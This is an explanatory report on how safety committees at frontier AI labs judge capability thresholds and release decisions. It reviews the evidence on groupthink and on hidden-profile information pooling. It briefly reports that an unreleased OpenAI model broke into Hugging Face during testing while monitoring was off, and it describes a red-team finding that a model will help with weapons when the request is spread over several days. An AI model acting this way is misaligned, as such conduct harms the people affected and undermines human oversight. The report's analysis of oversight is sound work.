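# Group Decision Failures in the Safety Committees of Frontier AI Labs: What the Evidence Supports

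## What the safety committees of AI labs decide

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can help with work that is dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding unknown flaws in software or planning experiments on pathogens, and each lab has a procedure in which a few people judge that danger before a model goes into use. A safety committee is any standing group inside a lab that reviews evidence of risk and recommends or decides whether the company may train a model further, use it internally or release it. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum, while Anthropic leaves the decision to two office-holders.

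The labs wrote these procedures themselves. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks.

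### The decisions

A committee usually has to decide first whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the lab has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new route without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Google DeepMind uses comparable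 "Critical Capability Levels" and, since April 2026, a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

Once a model is over a threshold, the committee has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can say it is confident in them and recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions of release. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks. That is a reasonable instruction, but it puts the burden on the member who wants to stop something.

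The next decision is whether to deploy a model, inside the company or outside it. Internal deployment matters because a model that helps write its successor's code can do damage even if no customer uses it.

Another decision, perhaps the most urgent, is whether to continue testing and training a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but kept testing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had more evidence and classed Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. The August decision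 was therefore based on incomplete evidence, and it immediately changed what staff could do. The August announcement does not identify who made the decision.

### The evidence

The evidence starts with automated evaluations, which OpenAI runs on every covered model before deployment. Score levels set in advance indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results, with any observations that affect their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the group wants more evidence, it can request a "deep dive", which can involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or a red team, meaning people assigned to find ways a model can cause harm before others do. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk.

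Red-teaming often ends in a sign-off, a recorded statement that testing is complete and that the company has dealt with the findings well enough to proceed. OpenAI lists expert red-teaming among its sources of evidence, but its framework does not set out a sign-off step. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company began a pilot in November 2026 in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) independently evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

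All of this evidence requires judgement. A test score shows what the testers managed to get the model to do, so OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A committee therefore receives documents that already reflect a good deal of judgement by other employees, and it has to add its own.

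### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

The table sets out the formal positions. Google DeepMind's entry is based partly on Google's *Progress Report* (2026), because the Google DeepMind framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

| Lab | Recommends | Decides | Oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | The board's Safety and Security Committee; the board may reverse a decision |
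| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary in one case |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Launch Review forum, for model releases | Not public for single releases; a council of senior managers and directors advises on long-term risks |

OpenAI publishes the most about its committee. Leadership appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and appoints its members for renewable one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation need not reflect a majority. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. It does not publish how many members the group has, how many must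 be present, whether they vote, or whether a dissenting member's view goes to the chief executive along with the recommendation. The Frontier Governance Framework does not fill these gaps, because it refers readers to the older document for details of deployment governance. It does add a useful requirement that the company write down, for each model covered, why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. It also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland oversight for EU purposes.

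These rules date from April 2025 and may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September the company was still classifying Astra under the existing framework. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which produces the evidence, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

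At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, described here as of version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with deployment and development. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the company's directors, normally receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism afterwards. Both must approve the report beforehand only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway (marginal risk). The trust can also demand an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

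Anthropic does not state what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Not every release comes with a Risk Report. Between reports, the officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. However, at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, which gives many people a chance to notice a mistake.

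Google DeepMind discloses the least. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, a model that has reached a threshold cannot be deployed externally, or internally where the deployment is high-risk, until the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. The section on governance is one paragraph long. A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that it leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The name of the Launch Review forum answers a small part of this objection, but Google describes the forum in one sentence, without giving its members or rules.

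### Conditions that make these decisions hard for a group

The groups that make these decisions are probably small and their members' knowledge is specialised, which matters when applying research on groups to them. An exact number is available only for Anthropic, where two people decide. A biologist who can judge a study of laboratory assistance may have to rely on a colleague to judge whether a monitoring system would catch an intruder, and that colleague may have to rely on the biologist to judge the study.

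Safety committees have little time to decide. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed evaluations that could keep up. The Astra conclusion took days. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

The people who judge the evidence usually have money at stake, because frontier labs commonly pay staff partly in shares and a delayed release can reduce what those shares are worth. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from holding a financial interest in the company, but it sets no such condition for the internal experts or the two people who decide.

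Finally, committees rarely find out whether they were right. Suppose one committee accepts a 1 per cent chance of severe harm with every release, and a more careful one accepts 0.1 per cent. The probability of getting through ten releases without severe harm is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, for the first committee and 0.999^10, or about 99 per cent, for the second, so ten harmless releases do little to show which committee is more careful. Committees also learn little from the releases they stop, because nobody sees what harm those would have done. A rare case of clear feedback came from an accident in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Monitoring was not running on that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what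 the model could do.

### Where a warning can get lost

Groupthink is one of two explanations that people who worry about safety committees tend to give. It is the psychologist Irving Janis's theory that cohesive groups under pressure seek agreement even when this makes their judgment less realistic. Members keep their doubts to themselves or talk one another out of them, and the group becomes more confident than its evidence justifies.

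A hidden profile is a decision in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. One member might know that a safeguard fails in long conversations, another that the monitoring system does not cover them, and a third that the product is built for them. Each fact looks tolerable by itself, so the group can miss the combined risk even if nobody is afraid to speak.

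Both explanations concern what happens among the members, and a safety decision has more stages than that. Take a red-team member who discovers that a model will help with a weapon if the user spreads the request over several days. That warning can get lost at four points:

1. It never reaches the committee. A colleague leaves it out when condensing the test results, or the red team runs out of time before writing it up.
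2. A member knows it but does not say it. Perhaps she assumes that everyone has read the full log, or the chair has already announced that he is satisfied.
3. A member says it, but the committee gives it too little weight. The others regard it as a curiosity, or recall that a similar finding did no harm last time.
4. The committee accepts it, and someone overrules or bypasses the committee. The chief executive releases the model anyway, or managers treat the launch as too minor for review.

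OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide doubtful cases about whether a model is covered, which makes it harder to bypass the group by relabelling a launch. But the framework also allows leadership to go ahead without the group. An outsider may see only that the company released a model it should have held back, whichever of the four failures was responsible. Their remedies have little in common, though. A secret ballot may bring out a doubt that a member was keeping to herself, but it cannot recover a finding that nobody put in the report, and a chief executive may still be free to ignore the result.

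## Groupthink: what the theory claims and what survived testing

Groupthink in a safety committee would keep a member from voicing a warning or lead the others to dismiss it. Irving Janis presented the theory in 1971, after reading the records of several American foreign-policy disasters. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which President Kennedy approved in 1961 and which failed within days. He also studied the failure to prepare for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the decision to send troops into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and he later added the Watergate cover-up. He compared these cases with two decisions he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

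In *Groupthink*, Janis ruled out stupidity as an explanation because Kennedy's advisers were exceptionally able. He thought that members of a close group try to keep up one another's morale, especially when they share responsibility for a vital decision, and are therefore less critical of each other's ideas, "even in their own thinking".

### Janis's model

The theory describes a causal chain, which *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out in full before criticising it. Certain conditions produce a strong wish for agreement, which Janis called concurrence-seeking. This wish produces eight symptoms, the symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides, and the defects make a good outcome unlikely.

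Janis's central condition for groupthink is cohesion, the members' attachment to one another and to the group, which he considered necessary but not sufficient. The organisation must also have faults, such as insulation from outside opinion, a leader who pushes a favoured option (directive leadership), a lack of methodical procedures, or members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The situation must also put the group under stress. This can happen when members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or when their confidence is low because they have recently failed, find the task too hard or see no morally acceptable choice.

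Janis illustrated the eight symptoms from his cases:

1. **Illusion of invulnerability.** The admiral commanding at Pearl Harbor joked about it when his intelligence chief told him that the Navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers.
2. **Collective rationalisation.** Some of President Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table. When someone asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was that another four weeks would.
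3. **Belief in the group's own morality.** Kennedy invited a senator to explain his misgivings about the Cuban invasion, then moved to the next item without asking for reactions.
4. **Stereotypes of opponents.** Kennedy's advisers believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Cuba's air force in a surprise attack.
5. **Pressure on dissenters.** Johnson greeted a sceptical aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".
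6. **Self-censorship.** Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected to the invasion in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in the meetings.
7. **Illusion of unanimity.** Members took silence for agreement, although Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held quite different assumptions about the plan.
8. **Mindguards**, members who shield the group from unwelcome information. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger that the president "has made up his mind" and that he should not push the matter further.

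The seven defects are more ordinary mistakes in decision-making. The group considers too few options and too few objectives, does not re-examine its preferred option or the ones it rejected, searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its preference, and makes no contingency plans.

Aldag and Fuller quote Janis as writing in 1989 that a few telltale symptoms are not enough to establish groupthink, and that an investigator must find "practically all the symptoms" along with the conditions that should precede them and the defects that should follow. He also did not believe that every cohesive group suffers from groupthink. Most people who use the word today ignore both restrictions. Rare disagreement among the members of a safety committee is at most one symptom, so it is not enough to show that the committee suffers from groupthink.

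The symptoms may not belong together. The psychologists Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt objected in 1980 that half of them have nothing to do with seeking agreement. In a passage that McGraw Hill reproduces in teaching material, they wrote that a theory should not be "a grab-bag of phenomena" that happened to occur together in six cases.

### What the historical cases can show

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and four colleagues tested the groupthink theory against historical records. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the case studies and experiments, considers this the most rigorous work of its kind. Tetlock's team studied Janis's seven cases and three more in which Janis had suspected groupthink: Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, the American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, and the operation to recover the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized.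 Using a method called a Q-sort, coders sorted a fixed set of statements by how well each one fit the group, working from the viewpoint of writers who had described the case. The team then compared each group's profile with ideal profiles of groupthink, careful decision-making, and other kinds of bad decision-making.

All seven of Janis's cases came out as he had classified them, and appeasement also fitted the groupthink profile. The *Mayaguez* and Iran decisions did not. Tetlock's team also estimated how strongly each stage of Janis's chain predicts the next. Faults of structure and procedure strongly predicted concurrence-seeking, which predicted the symptoms, which predicted the defects. Cohesion and stressful circumstances were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking. These results support the middle of the chain, but they come from ten cases and from authors who knew how each had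 ended.

Herek, Janis and Huth had already found support for the last link in 1987. They scored 19 international crises and found that the more defects an American administration's decision process had, the worse the outcome was for American interests. A safety committee can reasonably conclude that sloppy procedure is dangerous, but not that friendship or loyalty makes procedure sloppy, because the researchers did not test that.

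Later archival evidence supports Janis less well. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had become available since Janis wrote. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and wanted above all to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, sums this up as evidence of politics and not necessarily of groupthink. Robert Kennedy's rebuke to Schlesinger fits Kramer's account at least as well as Janis's. Schlesinger heard that the president had decided, and an adviser can fall silent at that point without feeling close to his colleagues.

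A more basic problem is that a study of fiascos alone cannot identify even the causes of fiascos, as Aldag and Fuller argue. Suppose close-knit groups make 80 of 100 important decisions, groups whose members hardly know each other make the other 20, and one decision in ten fails in either kind of group. Cohesion makes no difference here, but a researcher who collects only the ten failures will find a close-knit group behind eight of them and may wrongly blame cohesion. To avoid that mistake, the researcher would also have to count the successful decisions, 72 of which were made by close-knit groups.

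Janis did include two successes, but they do not support the argument about cohesion. Clark McCauley re-examined the cases in 1989 and split the missile crisis into a hasty first decision to respond with force and a careful second decision about how. Esser reports that cohesive groups made all eight of the resulting decisions, so cohesion could not distinguish the six bad ones from the two good ones. Insulation, a leader who promoted his own view, and similarity among members were better predictors.

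Hindsight adds to the difficulty because people who learn that a group failed tend to infer that it worked badly, as Aldag and Fuller note from earlier experiments. If the invasion had succeeded, Schlesinger would have had no reason to reproach himself in his memoirs for his silence, and nobody would have coded it as a symptom of groupthink. The same caution applies to Esser and Lindoerfer's 1989 study of the Challenger space shuttle launch, which had no comparison group.

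Investigators of a bad AI release will face this problem too. They will look for committee members who kept quiet and probably find some, but they will not know how many kept quiet before releases that went well.

### What happened in experiments

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by creating some of Janis's conditions in some groups but not others. Such experiments are surprisingly rare. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of any kind in the theory's first 25 years.

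The best experiments are probably those in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues. In the first experiment, 180 students worked in groups of three on a case about a factory team whose output had dropped, partly because work piled up at an ageing employee's station. Two coders rated each group's solution from 1 to 7. To create cohesion, the experimenters gave some groups a name and name tags and had them list what they had in common, while other groups listed their differences. To create threat, they filmed some groups and told them that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in training courses.

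Cohesive groups under threat scored an average of 2.39, as Janis would expect. Threatened groups without cohesion scored 3.87. Cohesive groups without threat scored 3.4, though this was not statistically significantly different from 2.39. Groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly as those with both, at 2.32. Cohesion therefore seemed to help groups that were not under threat and hurt those that were.

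In another experiment, with 123 students, Turner and colleagues made every group cohesive and again varied the threat. Groups under threat scored 2.17, and groups without it scored 3.66. The experimenters gave a third set of groups the same threat but also an excuse for doing badly. They played background music, told the students that it would probably harm their performance, and put up a sign about it in view of the camera. These groups scored 3.68, about the same as the groups without a threat. The music had no effect on performance in a pilot study, so the excuse apparently made the difference. The researchers concluded that cohesive groups under threat try to protect a good image of themselves, and that they decide better when failure would not reflect on them.

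This is the clearest experimental evidence that two of Janis's conditions can together damage a decision, but the symptoms did not appear together. Cohesion raised members' confidence and threat made them think more favourably about their solution, but neither symptom was strongest where both conditions were present. Members of cohesive groups also reported being more comfortable raising disagreements. The students rated themselves, however, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a group affected by groupthink may sincerely believe that it tolerates dissent. This is a fair defence of Janis, but it makes the full theory harder to test and gives no positive reason to believe it.

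The result about excuses is perhaps the most interesting one for a safety committee. A committee that has publicly vouched for its own testing may feel threatened by a late finding that the tests missed something. Turner and colleagues suspect that some of Janis's remedies could backfire in that situation. A "second-chance" meeting, at which members air their remaining doubts after a provisional decision, might lead them to defend the decision more strongly. This is a conjecture, and the evidence behind it comes from students discussing a factory, so it is too weak a reason to drop second meetings. It does suggest that a lab should treat a late discovery as a normal result of testing and not as an embarrassment to the committee.

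The evidence that holding members accountable for a decision, as distinct from threatening their image, can remedy groupthink is promising but thin. In a 1991 experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, which Esser describes, students played prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Those who expected to account for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women.

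Won-Woo Park's 2000 experiment is the broadest. He put 256 students into 64 groups, gave each group a 50-minute role-playing exercise and measured all 24 variables in Janis's model. Of 23 predicted relationships, two were statistically significant in the predicted direction and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Park called the theory only partially correct, which Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, thought remarkably generous. The group members were strangers to each other and nothing real depended on their choices, as Rose points out, so the experiment was a poor imitation of a White House crisis. But a poor imitation should mostly have produced no effects, so it is hard to explain the seven reversals that way.

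Little new evidence has appeared since. Aldag wrote in 2022 that the shortage of research had, if anything, become more apparent, and his main example of a test was still Park's. Meanwhile, people have used the theory to explain Brexit, juvenile gangs and the British government's response to Covid-19.

### Which parts hold up

Judging the parts of the theory separately is more useful, because a committee can act on a well-supported part even if the theory as a whole is wrong.

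| Part of the theory | Verdict | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full syndrome | Unsupported | Partial fits in historical cases; Park's experiment mostly negative |
| Cohesion as a cause | Largely unsupported; may do harm when combined with threat | Weak link in historical cases; no overall effect in laboratory studies |
| Directive leadership | Supported as a cause of narrower discussion; not shown to worsen decisions | Several student experiments and some historical cases |
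| Insulation | Mixed | Favourable historical cases; one laboratory study with contradictory results |
| Self-censorship | Real, but cohesion does not appear to cause it | Memoirs, student experiments and a survey of company teams |

Brian Mullen and colleagues' 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. Esser notes, however, that their data suggest cohesion may do harm when the group is large and its cohesion consists of personal liking rather than commitment to the task or pride in the group. Similarly, a 1993 experiment by Bernthal and Insko with 46 groups, which Rose includes in his review, found that groupthink was associated with social and emotional closeness but not with commitment to the task. People who join a safety committee because they care about preventing harm would have the less worrying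 kind of cohesion, though they may have both kinds.

A study of real teams gives some further reason for doubt. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large companies about a crisis each team had been through in the past year. They measured six of the eight symptoms of groupthink and found that these split into two clusters. Teams that scored high on the first cluster (pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship) reported more defects in their decision-making, a correlation of 0.44. Teams that scored high on the second (belief in the group's morality, the illusion of unanimity and the illusion of invulnerability) reported fewer defects and better results, with a correlation of 0.47 with performance.

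Team members rated their own performance, and a team that handled a crisis well may remember itself as united. Choi and Kim also warn that their measure of the second cluster was unreliable and that they divided the symptoms only after seeing the data. Still, the survey covered working groups with real problems, and it does not support adding up symptoms to get a groupthink score. An observer who counts a committee's confidence and sense of unity against it may be penalizing something harmless.

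Directive leadership is the part of the theory with the most consistent support. Matie Flowers (1977) trained the leaders of 40 student groups either to encourage discussion or to press for their own solution. The groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions to a school's staffing crisis and used fewer of the available facts. Carrie Leana (1985) had 52 groups decide whom a company should lay off. Those with directive leaders discussed fewer options and tended to adopt the leader's preference when the leader stated it early. In private, though, their members agreed with the leader's choice less than members of other groups did. Esser reports that Fodor and Smith (1982) found that groups also shared fewer facts under leaders with a strong need for power, and that Richardson (1994) found that directive leaders increased self-censorship.

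The results are mixed. In a 1986 study of student teams running a simulated company, Moorhead and Montanari found that leaders who promoted their own solution discouraged dissent, yet their teams considered more alternatives. Rose reports that when Ahlfinger and Esser tested promotional leadership again in 2001, they found that it affected only four of the 15 symptoms and defects.

Aldag and Fuller's stronger objection is that a directive leader is, almost by definition, someone who does not let the group explore alternatives, so it is unsurprising that such groups explore fewer. This is right about the number of options discussed, but it has less force against the findings on how much information members shared. Flowers, and also Fodor and Smith, gave each member some information that the others did not have and counted how much of it came up. A leader can argue for a solution while members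 still report what they know, so the definition does not explain why members reported less in these experiments. That result is disturbing for a committee whose members were chosen for their separate expertise.

The experiments do not show that the decisions were worse. Turner and Pratkanis note that the studies of leadership by Flowers, Leana, and Fodor and Smith provide no evidence of harm to performance, and Flowers did not measure the quality of decisions. It is an assumption that a committee that considers fewer facts and options will sometimes choose badly, though a reasonable one when the missing fact might be a way around a safeguard.

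**Insulation.** Esser's review includes only one laboratory study of insulation, by Moorhead and Montanari. Insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which he did not predict. The historical evidence is more favourable to the theory. McCauley found insulation among the best predictors in Janis's cases, and according to Rose, Schafer and Crichlow's 2002 study of 33 international decisions supports the importance of organisational faults as a class. Neither result separates insulation from the other faults that tend to accompany it. Labs have better reasons than groupthink research to let outsiders examine their evidence.

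**Self-censorship.** People do withhold doubts, as Schlesinger did, but Leana, Moorhead and Montanari, and Turner and colleagues all found less self-censorship in cohesive groups than in others. Janis himself wrote that members who feel accepted have less fear of being punished for what they say. He worried instead that they would lose their doubts altogether, without noticing. McCauley's reading of the cases suggests that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions complied in public without being convinced, while members in the other bad decisions had come to believe in the plan. As a remedy, a private conversation with the chair may bring out a doubt that a member is hiding, but not one she has talked herself out of.

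### A defence that gives up the special conditions

Groupthink could still be real even if most of these negative results are correct. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that its symptoms are common and do not need the special conditions that Janis described. Rose cites him for the claim that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis first envisaged. On this view, experimenters who compared cohesive with less cohesive groups should not have expected a difference, because ordinary groups also suppress dissent and become too sure of themselves. Cohesion's failure to predict groupthink would then be evidence against Janis's account of the causes, but not against the existence of groupthink.

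This is a good defence of the observation that groups conform, but a weaker defence of groupthink as a theory, which must claim more than conformity to be a separate idea. Twelve years before Baron, Aldag and Fuller had asked what would be unique to groupthink if an investigator needed only some of the symptoms and none of the causal order. Most groups that solve problems face pressure towards consensus, and it does no harm when the majority is right. Aldag adds that psychologists knew about excessive agreement long before Janis. Richard Schanck described in the 1930s how each member of a group can privately disagree and wrongly believe that he is the only one, and Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people will go along with a majority that is plainly mistaken.

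The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the theory, but they do not dispute a practical consequence of Baron's point. If conformity is common, a lab cannot protect itself by choosing committee members who dislike each other or have never met. It also cannot diagnose groupthink from a few symptoms, since committees that decide well will have them too.

### What a lab may infer

We therefore learn little about whether a safety committee works from knowing that its members are friends, came from the same research group and usually agree. McCauley's results give somewhat more reason to be suspicious of similar backgrounds than of friendship, but they rest on eight historical decisions. It would be more informative to know whether members have recently raised facts that counted against a release, and how the committee responded.

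The evidence better supports worrying about leaders who announce their views early. If the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who can settle its recommendation alone, opens a meeting by saying that the safeguards look adequate, the experiments suggest that members will share fewer facts and disagree less openly, even if they remain unconvinced. The same could happen if the chair says nothing but everyone already knows that the chief executive has promised a launch date. Janis recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at the start. This advice has more evidence behind it than anything else in his theory, and a committee can follow it with almost no effort.

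## Hidden profiles: why groups miss what their members separately know

Members have one less reason to stay silent when the chair withholds his opinion, but they may still leave out facts that would change the decision. Psychologists study this failure with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone knows favor a different option from the facts that only one member knows.

### A release decision with scattered facts

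Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether their lab should release a model. All three know four facts in favour, such as the model's low score on automated tests for dangerous abilities. Six other facts count against release, and each reviewer knows two that the others don't. For example, one knows that the testers abandoned a biology task because of a software fault, and another knows that a filter misses requests in some languages. For simplicity, every fact has the same weight.

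| | Facts for release | Facts against release |
|---|---|---|
| What each reviewer knows | 4 | 2 |
| What the three know together | 4 | 6 |

Each reviewer therefore arrives in favour of release, knowing four facts for it and two against. If the three pooled everything they knew, they would find six facts against release and four for it, and would hold the model back. Researchers call the four facts that everyone knows "shared information" and the other six, each of which only one reviewer knows, "unshared information".

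Discussion ought to correct the mistake, but the odds are against the unshared facts. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, regardless of what the others do. The fact stays out of the discussion only if everyone who knows it leaves it out, which has probability (1 − p)^k if k people know it. The probability that it comes up is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each of three members independently has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6^3, or 78 per cent, because any of them can mention it. A fact that only one of them knows comes up with probability 40 per cent. This gap arises even if nobody hides anything.

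At the end of the meeting, each reviewer still knows the four facts in favour of release and her own two against. She has also heard each of her colleagues' four unshared facts with probability p, so on average she now knows 2 + 4p facts against. If p is 0.4, the average is 3.6. With that many, she would still favour release, though a little less confidently. The average exceeds four only if p is greater than 0.5. But the number she hears varies by chance. At p = 0.4, she has an 18 per cent chance of hearing at least three of the four facts she lacked, which would turn her against release, and a 35 per cent chance of hearing exactly two, which would leave her undecided.

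Someone who knows only what she hears in the meeting, perhaps an executive who has not read the reports, is worse off. On average she hears 3.1 facts for release and 2.4 against, and the facts against would outnumber those for only if p exceeded about 0.63.

A larger committee does not solve the problem. If all eight members of a committee know the four favourable facts, each of those facts has a 98 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows still has a 40 per cent chance. Telling a second person helps more, because it raises that chance to 64 per cent. If two of the three reviewers knew each fact against release, each reviewer would also arrive with four facts for release and four against, and none would start out in favour.

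Real people do not mention facts at random or simply count them, so experiments are needed to find out whether groups do better or worse than this model predicts.

### The original experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good points, eight neutral ones and four bad ones. In 18 groups, every member read all the facts. In 38 others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. A therefore looked like a poor choice to most of them, although the members of each group had all the facts between them. Stasser and Titus took back the descriptions before the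 discussion and told everyone that other members might know things they did not.

Of the fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A. Of the groups with a hidden profile, 18 per cent did.

Discussion even reduced support for A slightly. In groups whose partial descriptions favoured B, the proportion of members who preferred A fell from 25 per cent before discussion to 20 per cent after it. In other groups, half the members read descriptions favouring B and half read descriptions favouring C. Stasser and Titus had expected the resulting argument to bring out A's merits, but support for A fell there too, from 21 to 17 per cent. Seven hidden-profile groups did choose A, and each included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

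The students also wrote down what they could remember before and after the discussion. In the hidden-profile groups, they remembered more of the winner's good points after it, although most students had already read those points. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, which other group members could have told them about. Much of the discussion apparently repeated what members already knew.

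Stasser and Titus use "best" to mean the option that most of the group's combined information supports, whether or not it is correct. A safety committee that pools everything its members know can still release a dangerous model if none of them knows the decisive fact.

### What later studies add

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two further results from the meta-analysis. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of their unshared facts (a correlation of 0.56). The share of discussion spent on unshared facts was more weakly correlated with decision quality (0.25). Mentioning every unshared fact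 seems to matter more than discussing those facts at length.

*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports a single experiment in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided.

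*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, covers 72 studies and 4,795 groups, including some working teams. Performance correlated at 0.50 with bringing out facts that only some members knew, and at 0.32 with talking openly in general. When researchers measured performance objectively, for example by profits, its correlation with information sharing of either kind was weaker, at 0.21.

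Two other results from Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch are more worrying for a safety committee. First, teams shared more information when members resembled one another and when more members could have found the right answer alone. The teams that most need to share therefore tend to share least, and a lab that puts a biologist, a security engineer and a lawyer on one committee has such a team. Second, groups favoured facts their members already had in common more strongly when nobody could demonstrate the right answer (0.86) than when somebody could (0.62). The higher figure comes from only four studies, but a release decision is a task where nobody can demonstrate the right answer.

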